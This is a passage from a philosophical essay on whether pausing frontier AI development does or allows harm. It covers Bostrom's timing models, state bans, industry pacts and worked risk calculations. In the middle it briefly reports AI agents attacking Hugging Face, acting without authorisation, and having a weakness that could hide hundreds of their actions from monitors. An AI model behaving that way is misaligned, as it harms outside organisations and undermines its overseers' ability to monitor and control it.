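Several proposals would have a government stop the work instead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland goes further and calls for a pause in AI research and development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban raises the same question as a pause about what a state does to the people who would have benefited.

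Under these proposals, the state would stop companies from offering help rather than withhold its own. Suppose a swimmer is about to save a drowning man, you hold her back, and he drowns. You did not put him in the water, but you did more than fail to save him, because he would have lived if you had not interfered. Matthew Hanser argued in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that preventing a rescue in this way belongs to its own category, distinct from both killing and letting die.

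The accounts of doing harm disagree about whether preventing a rescue counts as doing harm. On Quinn's test, holding the swimmer back counts, because your most direct contribution to the death is an action. Foot would be less likely to count it, since you did not start the sequence that leads to the drowning. On Woollard's account, it matters that the help was the swimmer's to give, not yours. However we settle this, step 2 is false of a state's ban if frontier AI would have saved people, because the state prevents a rescue and "at most allows harm" is too mild a description of that.

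Preventing a rescue can still be right. Suppose a police officer closes the path in Rescue before the driver reaches the walker. The officer prevents the rescue of the five, but few people would object, because the driver was not entitled to save them in that way. A state could defend a ban on the same grounds if building frontier AI would kill people.

But the officer knows a walker is on the path. If the path were almost certainly empty, closing it would wrong the five people waiting on the beach. A government is usually between these two situations, so it can't defend a ban by saying that it only let people die. It has to argue that the companies' conduct would have been too dangerous, which takes it back to steps 1 and 4.

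The design of the ban also matters. Amodei proposes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Doctors could still use the model during that time, so the rule would directly prevent few rescues, though it would delay later benefits. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A ban on all frontier training would also stop work that endangers nobody, and the state would owe an explanation to the people that work would have saved.

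### Whether governments can merely allow harm

The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think it is a mistake to sort a government's conduct into doing harm and allowing it. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they asked what would follow if executions deterred murder. One study they discussed estimated that each execution prevented about eighteen murders, though other researchers dispute such findings. An opponent of the death penalty might say that a state kills when it executes people but only lets murderers kill when it declines to. Sunstein and Vermeule replied that this contrast may hold for individuals but not for governments, because a government always has to choose among policies for dealing with what private people do. In their view, a government that chooses a policy under which more people are murdered can't claim to be a bystander.

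A government that leaves AI companies alone has also chosen a policy. It still approves data centres, enforces the companies' contracts and protects their trade secrets. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, it is as responsible for a catastrophe as for deaths that follow from a ban. Step 2 would then fail for governments, but a government could not excuse inaction by saying that the companies did the harm.

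One reply is that individuals always have to choose too. Bob chooses between stopping the boulder and driving to hospital, and if he drives on, he still only allows Victor's death. Adam Hosein argues in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* (2014) that some arguments against applying the distinction to states leave out how it works for individuals. Carol Steiker's reply, *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005), emphasises that an execution is a purposeful killing by the state, which differs morally from failing to prevent murders by others.

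Governments have duties to protect people that private citizens lack, which may explain why their omissions often seem as bad as their acts. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer behaves far worse than a tourist who does the same, but the lifeguard has still let the swimmer drown. The argument from policy choice also seems to prove too much. Most people think the police may not kill an innocent person to stop a gang from murdering two others, even though the government must have some policy for such cases.

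I find these replies convincing, but they don't help someone who wants to defend a ban with step 2. If the distinction applies to governments, it seems to favour permission, because a government that permits building allows companies to take risks, while a government that bans it uses force to prevent possible rescues. The defender of a ban has to rely on the point about the police officer, that a state may stop people from doing wrongful harm even when others would have benefited from the harm.

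### Agreements to pause

In his September essay, Amodei also proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A company that joined such an agreement would partly be withholding its own work and partly be trying to stop its competitors.

Two swimmers who see a man drowning might agree that neither will go in as long as the other stays ashore. If either can still change her mind and go in, both merely let him die. But if one tries to go in and the other holds her back, the one holding her back prevents a rescue. A pact to pause that companies are free to leave is like the first case. It becomes more like a ban once somebody can punish a company for leaving. Deception could have the same effect, for example if a company exaggerated a danger to get its competitors to stop.

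Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. If a government only permitted companies to agree on limits, they would still be withholding their own work voluntarily, but if it enforced the limits, the government would be preventing that work.

A company also bears more responsibility for the loss of AI's benefits if it pauses as part of a pact. If it paused alone, its competitors might supply the same benefits soon afterwards, but under a pact they have all paused too.

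| Who pauses, and how | Case or proposal from 2026 | Most plausible verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own work | OpenAI's 11-day pause; Anthropic's delay until January | Allows harm | Having turned other rescuers away |
| A company withdraws a system in use | OpenAI's suspension of internal use, on a small scale | Allows harm if the company has to keep the system running | Does harm if the system runs without the company, and perhaps if users already own the help or gave up alternatives for it |
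| A state forbids others to build | Amodei's blocking power; the Casar and Sanders bill | Prevents a rescue | Nothing, if AI would have saved people, but the ban is easier to justify if building would do wrongful harm |
| Companies agree to pause | Amodei's coordination among companies | Allows harm while members can leave | Prevents a rescue once someone enforces the pact |

An international halt would combine several of these. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American development resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race,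 and then as slowly as possible without losing. Under a treaty, each government would promise the others to halt development and would enforce the halt against its own companies, by force if necessary. It would then be agreeing to withhold rescues itself and also preventing its companies from carrying them out.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks that international approvals would be harder to organise than a halt, partly because countries might have to share sensitive technology. The moral case for approvals is that a halt without them also holds back builders who would have harmed nobody, whereas an approver can act like an officer who lets cars through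 when the path is clear.

Amodei objects to pausing partly because he fears that authoritarian states left out of the pause would build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties. If everyone complied, his fear about authoritarian states would no longer apply. His belief that AI will bring great benefits would still count against the pause, and the governments enforcing it would still be preventing rescues.

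### Letting oneself do harm

A company can postpone its next model and keep its current ones running. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. If a system already in use turns out to be dangerous, its developer's position differs from that of a stranger who could help. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have written about people who let themselves do harm, meaning that they start a harmful sequence and then fail to stop it. Hanna's example is someone who poisons a teapot and then says nothing about it.

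Two of our judgements about her are hard to reconcile. She must put her own victim before strangers, which Persson calls the self-other divide, and she may not kill a bystander to deliver the warning, which Persson calls the present-self focus. It is hard to explain why she may not kill one person to avoid killing two if her silence is simply doing harm, or why her victim comes before a larger number of strangers if it is merely allowing harm.

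Unruh proposes that the agent allows harm but has special obligations to the people she has wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations are stronger than the duty to help strangers and weaker than the duty not to harm anyone. Unruh also considers a third category, which she jokingly calls "dallowing", but thinks it would raise more questions than it answered.

Persson suspects that people who care especially about their own wrongs may just want to protect their own moral record. On Unruh's proposal, though, the poisoner should act because of what she owes her victim, not to protect her record. Hanna objects that obligations to past victims can't explain our duties to people we have not yet wronged. In his example, someone who will become violent while sleepwalking should buy an expensive drug to prevent it, even if donating the money would prevent more harm. Unruh replies that we can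 have obligations to people we foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive drunk should book a taxi before going out. A developer that expects to cut corners under pressure next year might likewise have to bind itself now.

Unruh thinks that companies and governments can let themselves do harm because they persist while their members change. In her example, a city council buys cheap switches for its railway and years later fails to replace the faulty switches. The council lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that failed to push for new switches merely allows the harm. A new chief executive who takes over an AI company is in the council's position. A competitor that notices a flaw in the company's AI and keeps quiet is more like the pressure group, unless it helped to create the flaw.

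OpenAI has done some of what this obligation requires. Warning people and repairing the system are roughly what the poisoner should do about the tea. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

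The obligation may apply even when the developer was not careless. Unruh imagines that someone else mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar. The poisoner was not at fault, but once she learns what was in the jar, she should still help the people at the teapot before she helps strangers. Amodei's standard for legal liability, which thezvi quotes, makes companies responsible for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that standard, a developer that tested its model properly might owe no damages for the original release. Once it discovered the danger, though, it would still have to act, and leaving the system running would soon stop being reasonable.

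Developers often don't know whether a system is dangerous. In another of Unruh's cases, the agent isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either pour it away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the agent is at least permitted to pour the tea away, even if she is only 75 per cent certain that she poisoned it. Few developers would be that confident that their model was going to kill someone, so the case supports a recall only when the evidence of danger is strong.

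A recall can also bring back an earlier danger. In Hanna's case Two Buttons, an agent has started a threat to five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill one other person, and can then press a second button that cancels both effects. Hanna thinks the agent would have to press the second button, because she should never have pressed the first. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that perhaps the agent is not permitted to endanger them again. A developer could face this choice if it released a model that helped attackers, then released another that protected people from those attacks but harmed some of them in a different way. Withdrawing the protective model would be more than withholding help, because the developer created the danger that would return.

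Unruh adds a third button that disables the second in advance. Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. If we should reverse wrong decisions when we can, it seems we should also avoid making them irreversible. But giving up the power to recall a model may be permissible if the developer would only use that power wrongly. Carlsmith's proposal to "build the brakes", which would let people restrain AI development later, is attractive because it helps keep wrong decisions reversible.

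This raises another problem for step 2. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems will be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Some of these threats may come from a company's own earlier models. If only a new system could stop those threats, a company that paused would let itself do harm, which is harder to justify than merely allowing harm.

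Even so, a developer is not permitted to repair the damage from its last model by training a new one that would also do harm. It can make repairs without training a more capable model. It can assign more people to the work, as Anthropic did when it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur. It can also use the models it already has, as OpenAI did when it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments.

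## What a pause would let happen, and to whom

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from old age and illness. Some would live longer if medicine were better, and more capable AI might improve it sooner. If AI would have made the world richer, a pause would also keep some people poor for longer. It would leave other dangers in place, such as pandemics and wars, which more advanced AI might have helped to prevent.

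Some of these losses are harms that a pause fails to prevent, and others are benefits it fails to provide. If a woman dies of cancer at 50 because a pause delayed the drug she needed, whoever ordered the pause has allowed her to come to harm. If a healthy man dies at 90 when AI could have helped him live to 300, he has missed something good, but it is less natural to say that anyone allowed him to come to harm. Most people think that preventing harm matters more than providing an equal benefit. For example, a doctor with one free hour should spend it relieving a patient's pain rather than making a contented patient happier. So defenders of building have a stronger objection to a pause when they point to untreated cancer and hunger than when they point to missed centuries of life. Deaths from ageing are harder to classify, because everyone expects them but they usually come with disease.

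### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the losses from delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have bypass surgery. He thinks some writers' comparison of building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive is going to die anyway. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small but growing daily risk of dying. The operation might kill him at once, but if it works, he gains many healthy years. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying in the meantime.

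Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, as it is for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

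(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

On these assumptions, people alive today would gain from a launch as long as the chance that it would kill them all is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a smaller gain, in which successful AI gives people 60 more years instead of 40. The break-even risk then falls to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if those years are also twice as good. Most of the case for accepting a very high risk therefore depends on extremely long lives, which are the hardest part of the gain to describe as a harm prevented.

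Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who has lived to about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He thinks this view seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which advanced medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value more life, but it shows only that the benefit would be large. Failing to provide a benefit doesn't count as allowing harm just because the benefit is large.

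### How long to wait

In his next model, Bostrom lets people postpone the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of catastrophe if AI is launched today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. The table shows some of its results.

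| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

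If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it is worth waiting in this model until the risk reaches about 19 per cent, wherever it started. By then, another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, each losing an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

But the death rate of 2.5 per cent makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom chose that rate because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. About 170,000 people now die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The average of 40 years can still be right, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 per cent, the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent would be about eleven years rather than eight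 months. A more realistic answer is between the two.

Bostrom changes several other assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, the eight-month wait becomes more than two and a half years. Risk aversion also favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. If AI would also make life much better, launching sooner makes sense.

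The best time to launch also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one, while a healthy young person can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, favours an earlier launch. A long pause would therefore be hardest on people who are already badly off.

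### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence. In the second, a developer has an AGI system but hasn't deployed it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of somewhat slower progress. By then the easiest problems would be solved, so further waiting would achieve less.

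In many versions of this model, the best pause comes after AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also best to reach AGI faster than the world otherwise would, so that the most productive safety work can start earlier. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer following this advice would train its system quickly but wait before releasing it.

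Another version lets the developer learn from safety tests. The system's initial risk has seven possible values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe therefore passes four times out of five. The tests rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, but they help identify very dangerous systems. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

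All this assumes that a developer can safely hold back a finished system. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's fear that if a company delayed deploying a very powerful AI it had built, someone might steal the system or it might leak. The system could also attack outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

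Writers also disagree about whether a developer could stop at the right moment. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. *AI pause the case for ASAP* predicts instead that pausing now would make a later pause more likely, and adds that the danger keeps growing during the time it takes to slow down. There may not be much time left for an early pause. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody intervenes.

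The risk of theft and the time a developer needs to stop both weaken the case for hurrying towards AGI. They do not undermine Bostrom's point that safety research may be more productive once the real system exists, but a developer can take advantage of this only if it can already contain the system and stop when it needs to.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom considers only people who already exist, so his models address a narrower question than whether humanity should build superintelligence. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

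Haggstrom has little sympathy for this disclaimer in *Full speed ahead!*. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold conclusion but can retreat to a modest one under criticism. If anyone calls the advice reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom also objects that the models measure people's welfare and mostly ignore what they want. He cares about future generations himself, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

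He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient normally decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would refuse. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a total ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Majority consent would be far better than letting a few executives decide, but it is not much like medical consent. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses just because most of the others on the ward want the operation to go ahead. Majority consent also leaves out people who are not yet born, since they can't consent to anything.

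Readers raised similar objections online, and Bostrom replied to some. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. But he thought it might be one part of a more complex view, and that it was worth working out what each part implies. He agreed that people want their children to live happy lives, which favours a later launch, but said they also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier one. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who might live in the far future.

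One critic answered that existing people also care about humanity's future, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, since someone can spend far more on her own house than on her unborn great-grandchildren and still be horrified at the thought of a world without people. Bostrom's reply justifies studying the interests of existing people separately, but that isn't enough to support his comparison with surgery, which works only if nobody but the patient has much at stake.

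The models also treat everyone's death as the bad outcome. Another critic feared a worse one, in which powerful people keep control of AI and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom notes, however, that AI with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. If so, the acceptable risk of building such AI would be higher.

### Who pays for a delay

Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for pausing, has estimated that a pause that delayed major medical discoveries by ten years could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today. This is right only if AI produces very powerful treatments, perhaps including a cure for ageing, almost everyone receives them quickly, and the pause delays them by the full ten years.

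Even then, a billion seems too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die from all causes in ten years. The total will rise as the world's population ages, but AI could not prevent every death, and new drugs take years to test and distribute. A pause on more powerful models would also leave today's models in use, and these could still transform medicine, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). If they do, fewer people would die because of a pause, and it would be reasonable to wait longer for safer systems. In one of Bostrom's examples, people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years might then carry no greater risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

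A fixed pause would still let a lot of harm happen, but mainly to people who are alive now or born before it ends. Suppose a cure for a heart disease would have arrived in 2035, and a ten-year pause moves it to 2045. The people it would have saved in those ten years die because of the delay. Someone who first needs the cure in 2060 receives it either way. Later generations might get other inventions late too, but they would still get them.

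A catastrophe would not be limited in this way. Any survivors and their descendants might have to live with the damage for centuries. If nobody survived, there would be no later generations.

Even if we count only people alive today, a short pause might save more lives than it loses. Suppose AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 62 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the population, would then die because of a one-year delay. The delay would still save more lives in expectation if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting later generations would strengthen the case for pausing. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays can be justified if they lower the risk of extinction.

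The people who lose out from a pause are often not the ones who benefit. An 85-year-old may lose her only chance of a cure so that others can use AI more safely after she is dead. Bostrom points out that she might still prefer a somewhat later launch if she cares about her grandchildren. But not everyone has grandchildren, and there are no plans to ask people in her position what they would prefer.

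### If the pause never ends

The losses from a temporary pause would fall mainly on people alive today. If the pause became permanent, every later generation would also lose the benefits of advanced AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of this. Its main examples are bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, because it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them.

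In November 2026, two writers disagreed about the risk that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk is small. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it.

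In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy argues that AI progress in the short run depends on an enormous flow of investment. If a pause broke that momentum, in wolajacy's view, investors would be hard to win back, and the result would probably be an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress.

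This is a reason to expect a slow restart, but not a permanent stop. wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving, which would make the same AI systems cheaper to build over time. The comparison with cloning is also weak. Few people have much to gain from human cloning, so few campaign to allow it, whereas almost everyone could want a cure for ageing. But someone who is 70 now would probably not live to the end of a thirty-year AI winter.

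Bostrom describes two ways in which delay might go on indefinitely without anyone intending it. People might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Or each new group of leaders might have its own good reasons to postpone, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the decision.

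How likely a pause is to become permanent therefore depends on who imposes it. When a leading company gives up some of its lead, as Anthropic did by delaying its next model, the pause can last only until competitors catch up. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is much more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Some people would welcome a very long pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades, and that its supporters might strengthen so that it could last indefinitely.

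Suppose, for illustration, that a short pause would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. On Bostrom's figures, existing people would get an average of 1,120 more years if AI is launched now, 1,260 if it is launched after a pause, and 40 if the pause becomes permanent. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, pausing is better if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 11 per cent. If Grace is right that this chance is low, pausing is probably better, but someone who expects a winter lasting longer than their own lifetime will disagree.

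A permanent ban differs from extinction because each generation that lives under the ban can lift it. A government that keeps it in place is also preventing people from being saved, so those who first imposed it aren't solely responsible for everything that later generations lose. They would bear much more of the responsibility if they had set up enforcement that their successors could not dismantle.

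## When the harm is only a risk

Step 4 of the argument is the claim that a risk of doing harm is harder to justify than an equal risk of allowing harm. In 1989 Shelly Kagan pointed out how hard it is to extend a constraint on doing harm to risks. Almost everything people do might harm somebody. A constraint that forbids every act that could kill would forbid driving to the shops, but one that forbids only acts that are certain to kill would allow a drunk to drive home through a crowd, because he might not hit anyone.

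### Why a fixed cut-off fails

One compromise is to apply the constraint only when the probability of harm is high enough, say above 1 per cent, but this cut-off ignores how many people might be harmed. MacAskill and Mogensen test the idea with a case they call Button. You are about to press a button that will certainly bring you a modest benefit and has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of killing one person. The cut-off lets you press it. Then you learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. The cut-off still lets you press it, because the probability hasn't changed, but you clearly need to think again.

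A cut-off also fails when someone adds to a risk that is already above it. Unruh imagines a driver who speeds up near a pedestrian already in danger on a slippery road. As Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have argued, a cut-off can also permit several acts individually but forbid them together. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from each release is below the cut-off, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8.6 per cent.

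Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that the result can even depend on how we describe the danger. We could divide a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe into ten more specific catastrophes, such as an engineered plague or an attack on power grids, each with a chance of half a per cent. Each chance is then small enough to ignore, although the total danger is the same.

Kagan suggested a sliding threshold: the lower the probability of harm, the less good it takes to justify an act. Douglas Portmore objects that this still ignores how many people face the risk. Unruh avoids the problem by describing how strong our reasons are, without saying directly which acts are permissible. She argues that, whatever the probability, we have a stronger reason against an act that might do harm than against one that is equally likely to allow the same harm. For example, pushing a boulder that has a one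 in ten chance of crushing someone is harder to justify than failing to stop one that has the same chance.

This is very plausible, and it is nearly the same as step 4. But the conclusion in step 5 needs further support, because options with equal expected harm can involve very different probabilities. Building carries a small chance of an enormous harm, while some deaths during a pause are almost certain. Unruh accepts that the reason not to push a boulder that has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone may be weaker than the reason to save a person who will otherwise certainly die. So we also need a way to weigh a harm's probability against its size.

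She has a separate explanation of why people may drive. If morality forbade us to use cars or ovens because of the small risks to others, we would lose much of our control over our own bodies and belongings. This doesn't justify dropping stones from a balcony onto the pavement for fun, because someone who gave up that hobby would lose very little. A ban on training more capable models would be a much greater loss to a company, but it could go on selling the models it already has. The permission also covers only small risks, and even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is not a small risk.

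### Lazar's method

Lazar weighs the probability of a harm against its size by adapting decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. One of his examples is a fire crew deciding whether to burn off dry scrub near a town. The burn will make the town safer if the weather holds, but the fire may destroy the town if the wind changes. The crew multiplies the strength of its moral reasons in each kind of weather by the probability of that weather, and adds the results.

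Many deontologists, who think it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome, suspect that this reduces morality to producing good consequences. Lazar replies that the ranking can reflect whatever matters morally. The crew can count killing a resident as worse than letting one die, and a parent can give extra weight to saving their own child.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that we can compare our reasons with one another. Lazar argues against people who think nothing can be compared with killing an innocent person. If we can't compare killing someone with saving a beautiful national park, he says, then we can't compare even a tiny chance of killing someone with saving the park. If we could compare them, we could raise the chance little by little until the two reasons balanced, and then work out how a certain killing compares. Since almost any choice might kill someone,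 we could never choose rationally. An absolutist who ranks avoiding killing above every possible benefit has a similar problem, because even the smallest chance of killing would then outweigh all the good an act could do.

The second assumption is that an outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so that a 2 per cent chance counts twice as much as a 1 per cent chance. Lazar admits that this is surprisingly hard to justify. He argues that we can always get the same verdict by changing the weight we give an outcome instead of how much its probability counts, and that moral considerations belong in the weights.

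He believes that a soldier who kills an innocent person acts more wrongly the more likely it seemed beforehand that the victim was innocent, because taking a larger risk shows more disrespect. If the same is true of AI, a developer who went ahead despite a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe would wrong its victims more than one who had good reason to put the chance at one in a million. The extra weight we give to doing harm rather than allowing it would then depend on the size of the risk, and the weight we give to a killing that is certain might be too high for a 5 per cent risk.

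### A worked example

The figures in this example are all illustrative. Suppose that building now has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The alternative is a ten-year pause, during which about 600 million people would die of all causes. AI could have prevented a share f of those deaths.

Assume first that AI poses no danger after the pause, either because nobody builds it or because it has become perfectly safe. If harm done and harm allowed weigh the same, building now is better only when 600 million × f is more than 400 million, which means AI would have to prevent over two thirds of all deaths in the next ten years. If harm done weighs five times as much, the expected deaths from building count as 2,000 million, while those from pausing count as at most 600 million. At any weight above 1.5, building is worse even if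 AI would have prevented every death.

But this comparison favours the pause too much, because a pause that ends in building leaves some risk. Suppose the company builds after ten years and the risk is then 4 per cent, or 320 million expected deaths. Building now adds only one percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths. At equal weights, building now is better if AI could have prevented more than about 13 per cent of the deaths during the pause. At a weight of five, the 80 million count as 400 million, so the break-even share is again two thirds.

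| Risk when the pause ends | Break-even share, equal weights | Break-even share, harm done weighs five times as much | Weight above which building now can't win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Building can't win | 1.5 |
| 3% | 27% | Building can't win | 3.75 |
| 4% | 13% | 67% | 7.5 |
| 4.5% | 7% | 33% | 15 |

If building will happen either way, the initial risk matters less than how much the pause reduces it. A pause that cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent would give the same results as one that cut it from 5 to 4. People may therefore disagree about a pause despite agreeing about the danger, because they expect different amounts of progress in safety research. A pause may also have the support of people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

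The sums omit two corrections that nearly cancel out at equal weights. AI would prevent deaths only if there were no catastrophe, which weakens the case for building, but some victims of a catastrophe would have died within ten years anyway, which strengthens it. The example also counts every death equally, although the people who die during a pause would mostly be old and a catastrophe would kill children too. It leaves out wars or pandemics that might happen during the pause, as well as the future people with whom the argument began.

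Some philosophers would reject the calculation itself. Sergio Tenenbaum argues against multiplying moral values by probabilities. Others would give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, which would count against building, because the worst outcome of building is that everyone dies. An absolutist would say that a constraint can't be weighed against benefits, but would still have to explain why people may drive, since driving also risks killing someone.

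### When the constraint gives way

A weight of five is quite low by ordinary standards. It would permit the driver in Rescue to run over the walker to save six people, but most people who think she must stop when there are five on the beach would probably think she must also stop when there are six.

Few people think the constraint holds regardless of the numbers. On a moderate view that Unruh describes, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million, so the threshold lies somewhere in between. In the first version of the example, building saves at most 1.5 people for each person it is expected to kill. In the version where the pause ends at a risk of 4 per cent, it saves at most 7.5. Both figures are much closer to the five people on the beach than to a million. On these figures, someone who would stop the jeep has good reason to favour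 the pause, unless they think the special weight of killing shrinks when the risk is small.

Different figures would change the answer. Suppose killing weighs 20 times as much as letting die and AI could prevent half the deaths during a ten-year pause. Building now would then be better if the pause reduced the risk by less than about 0.19 percentage points. Someone who believes safety research achieves almost nothing until more capable systems exist could therefore give killing a very high weight and still oppose pausing.

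Even if the benefits are large enough to override the constraint, a developer may not have to build. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, argue that when a normally wrong act is permissible as the lesser evil, it is often permissible but not required. If they are right, a company might be allowed either to take the risk or to refuse. Ordinary decision theory rules this out because it always requires the best option. A break-even point in the table may therefore show when building becomes permissible without showing that pausing has become wrong.

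### Justifying a risk to each person

The example adds up deaths across the population. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, think that an act must instead be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare individuals' complaints and do not let many small complaints add up to a large one.

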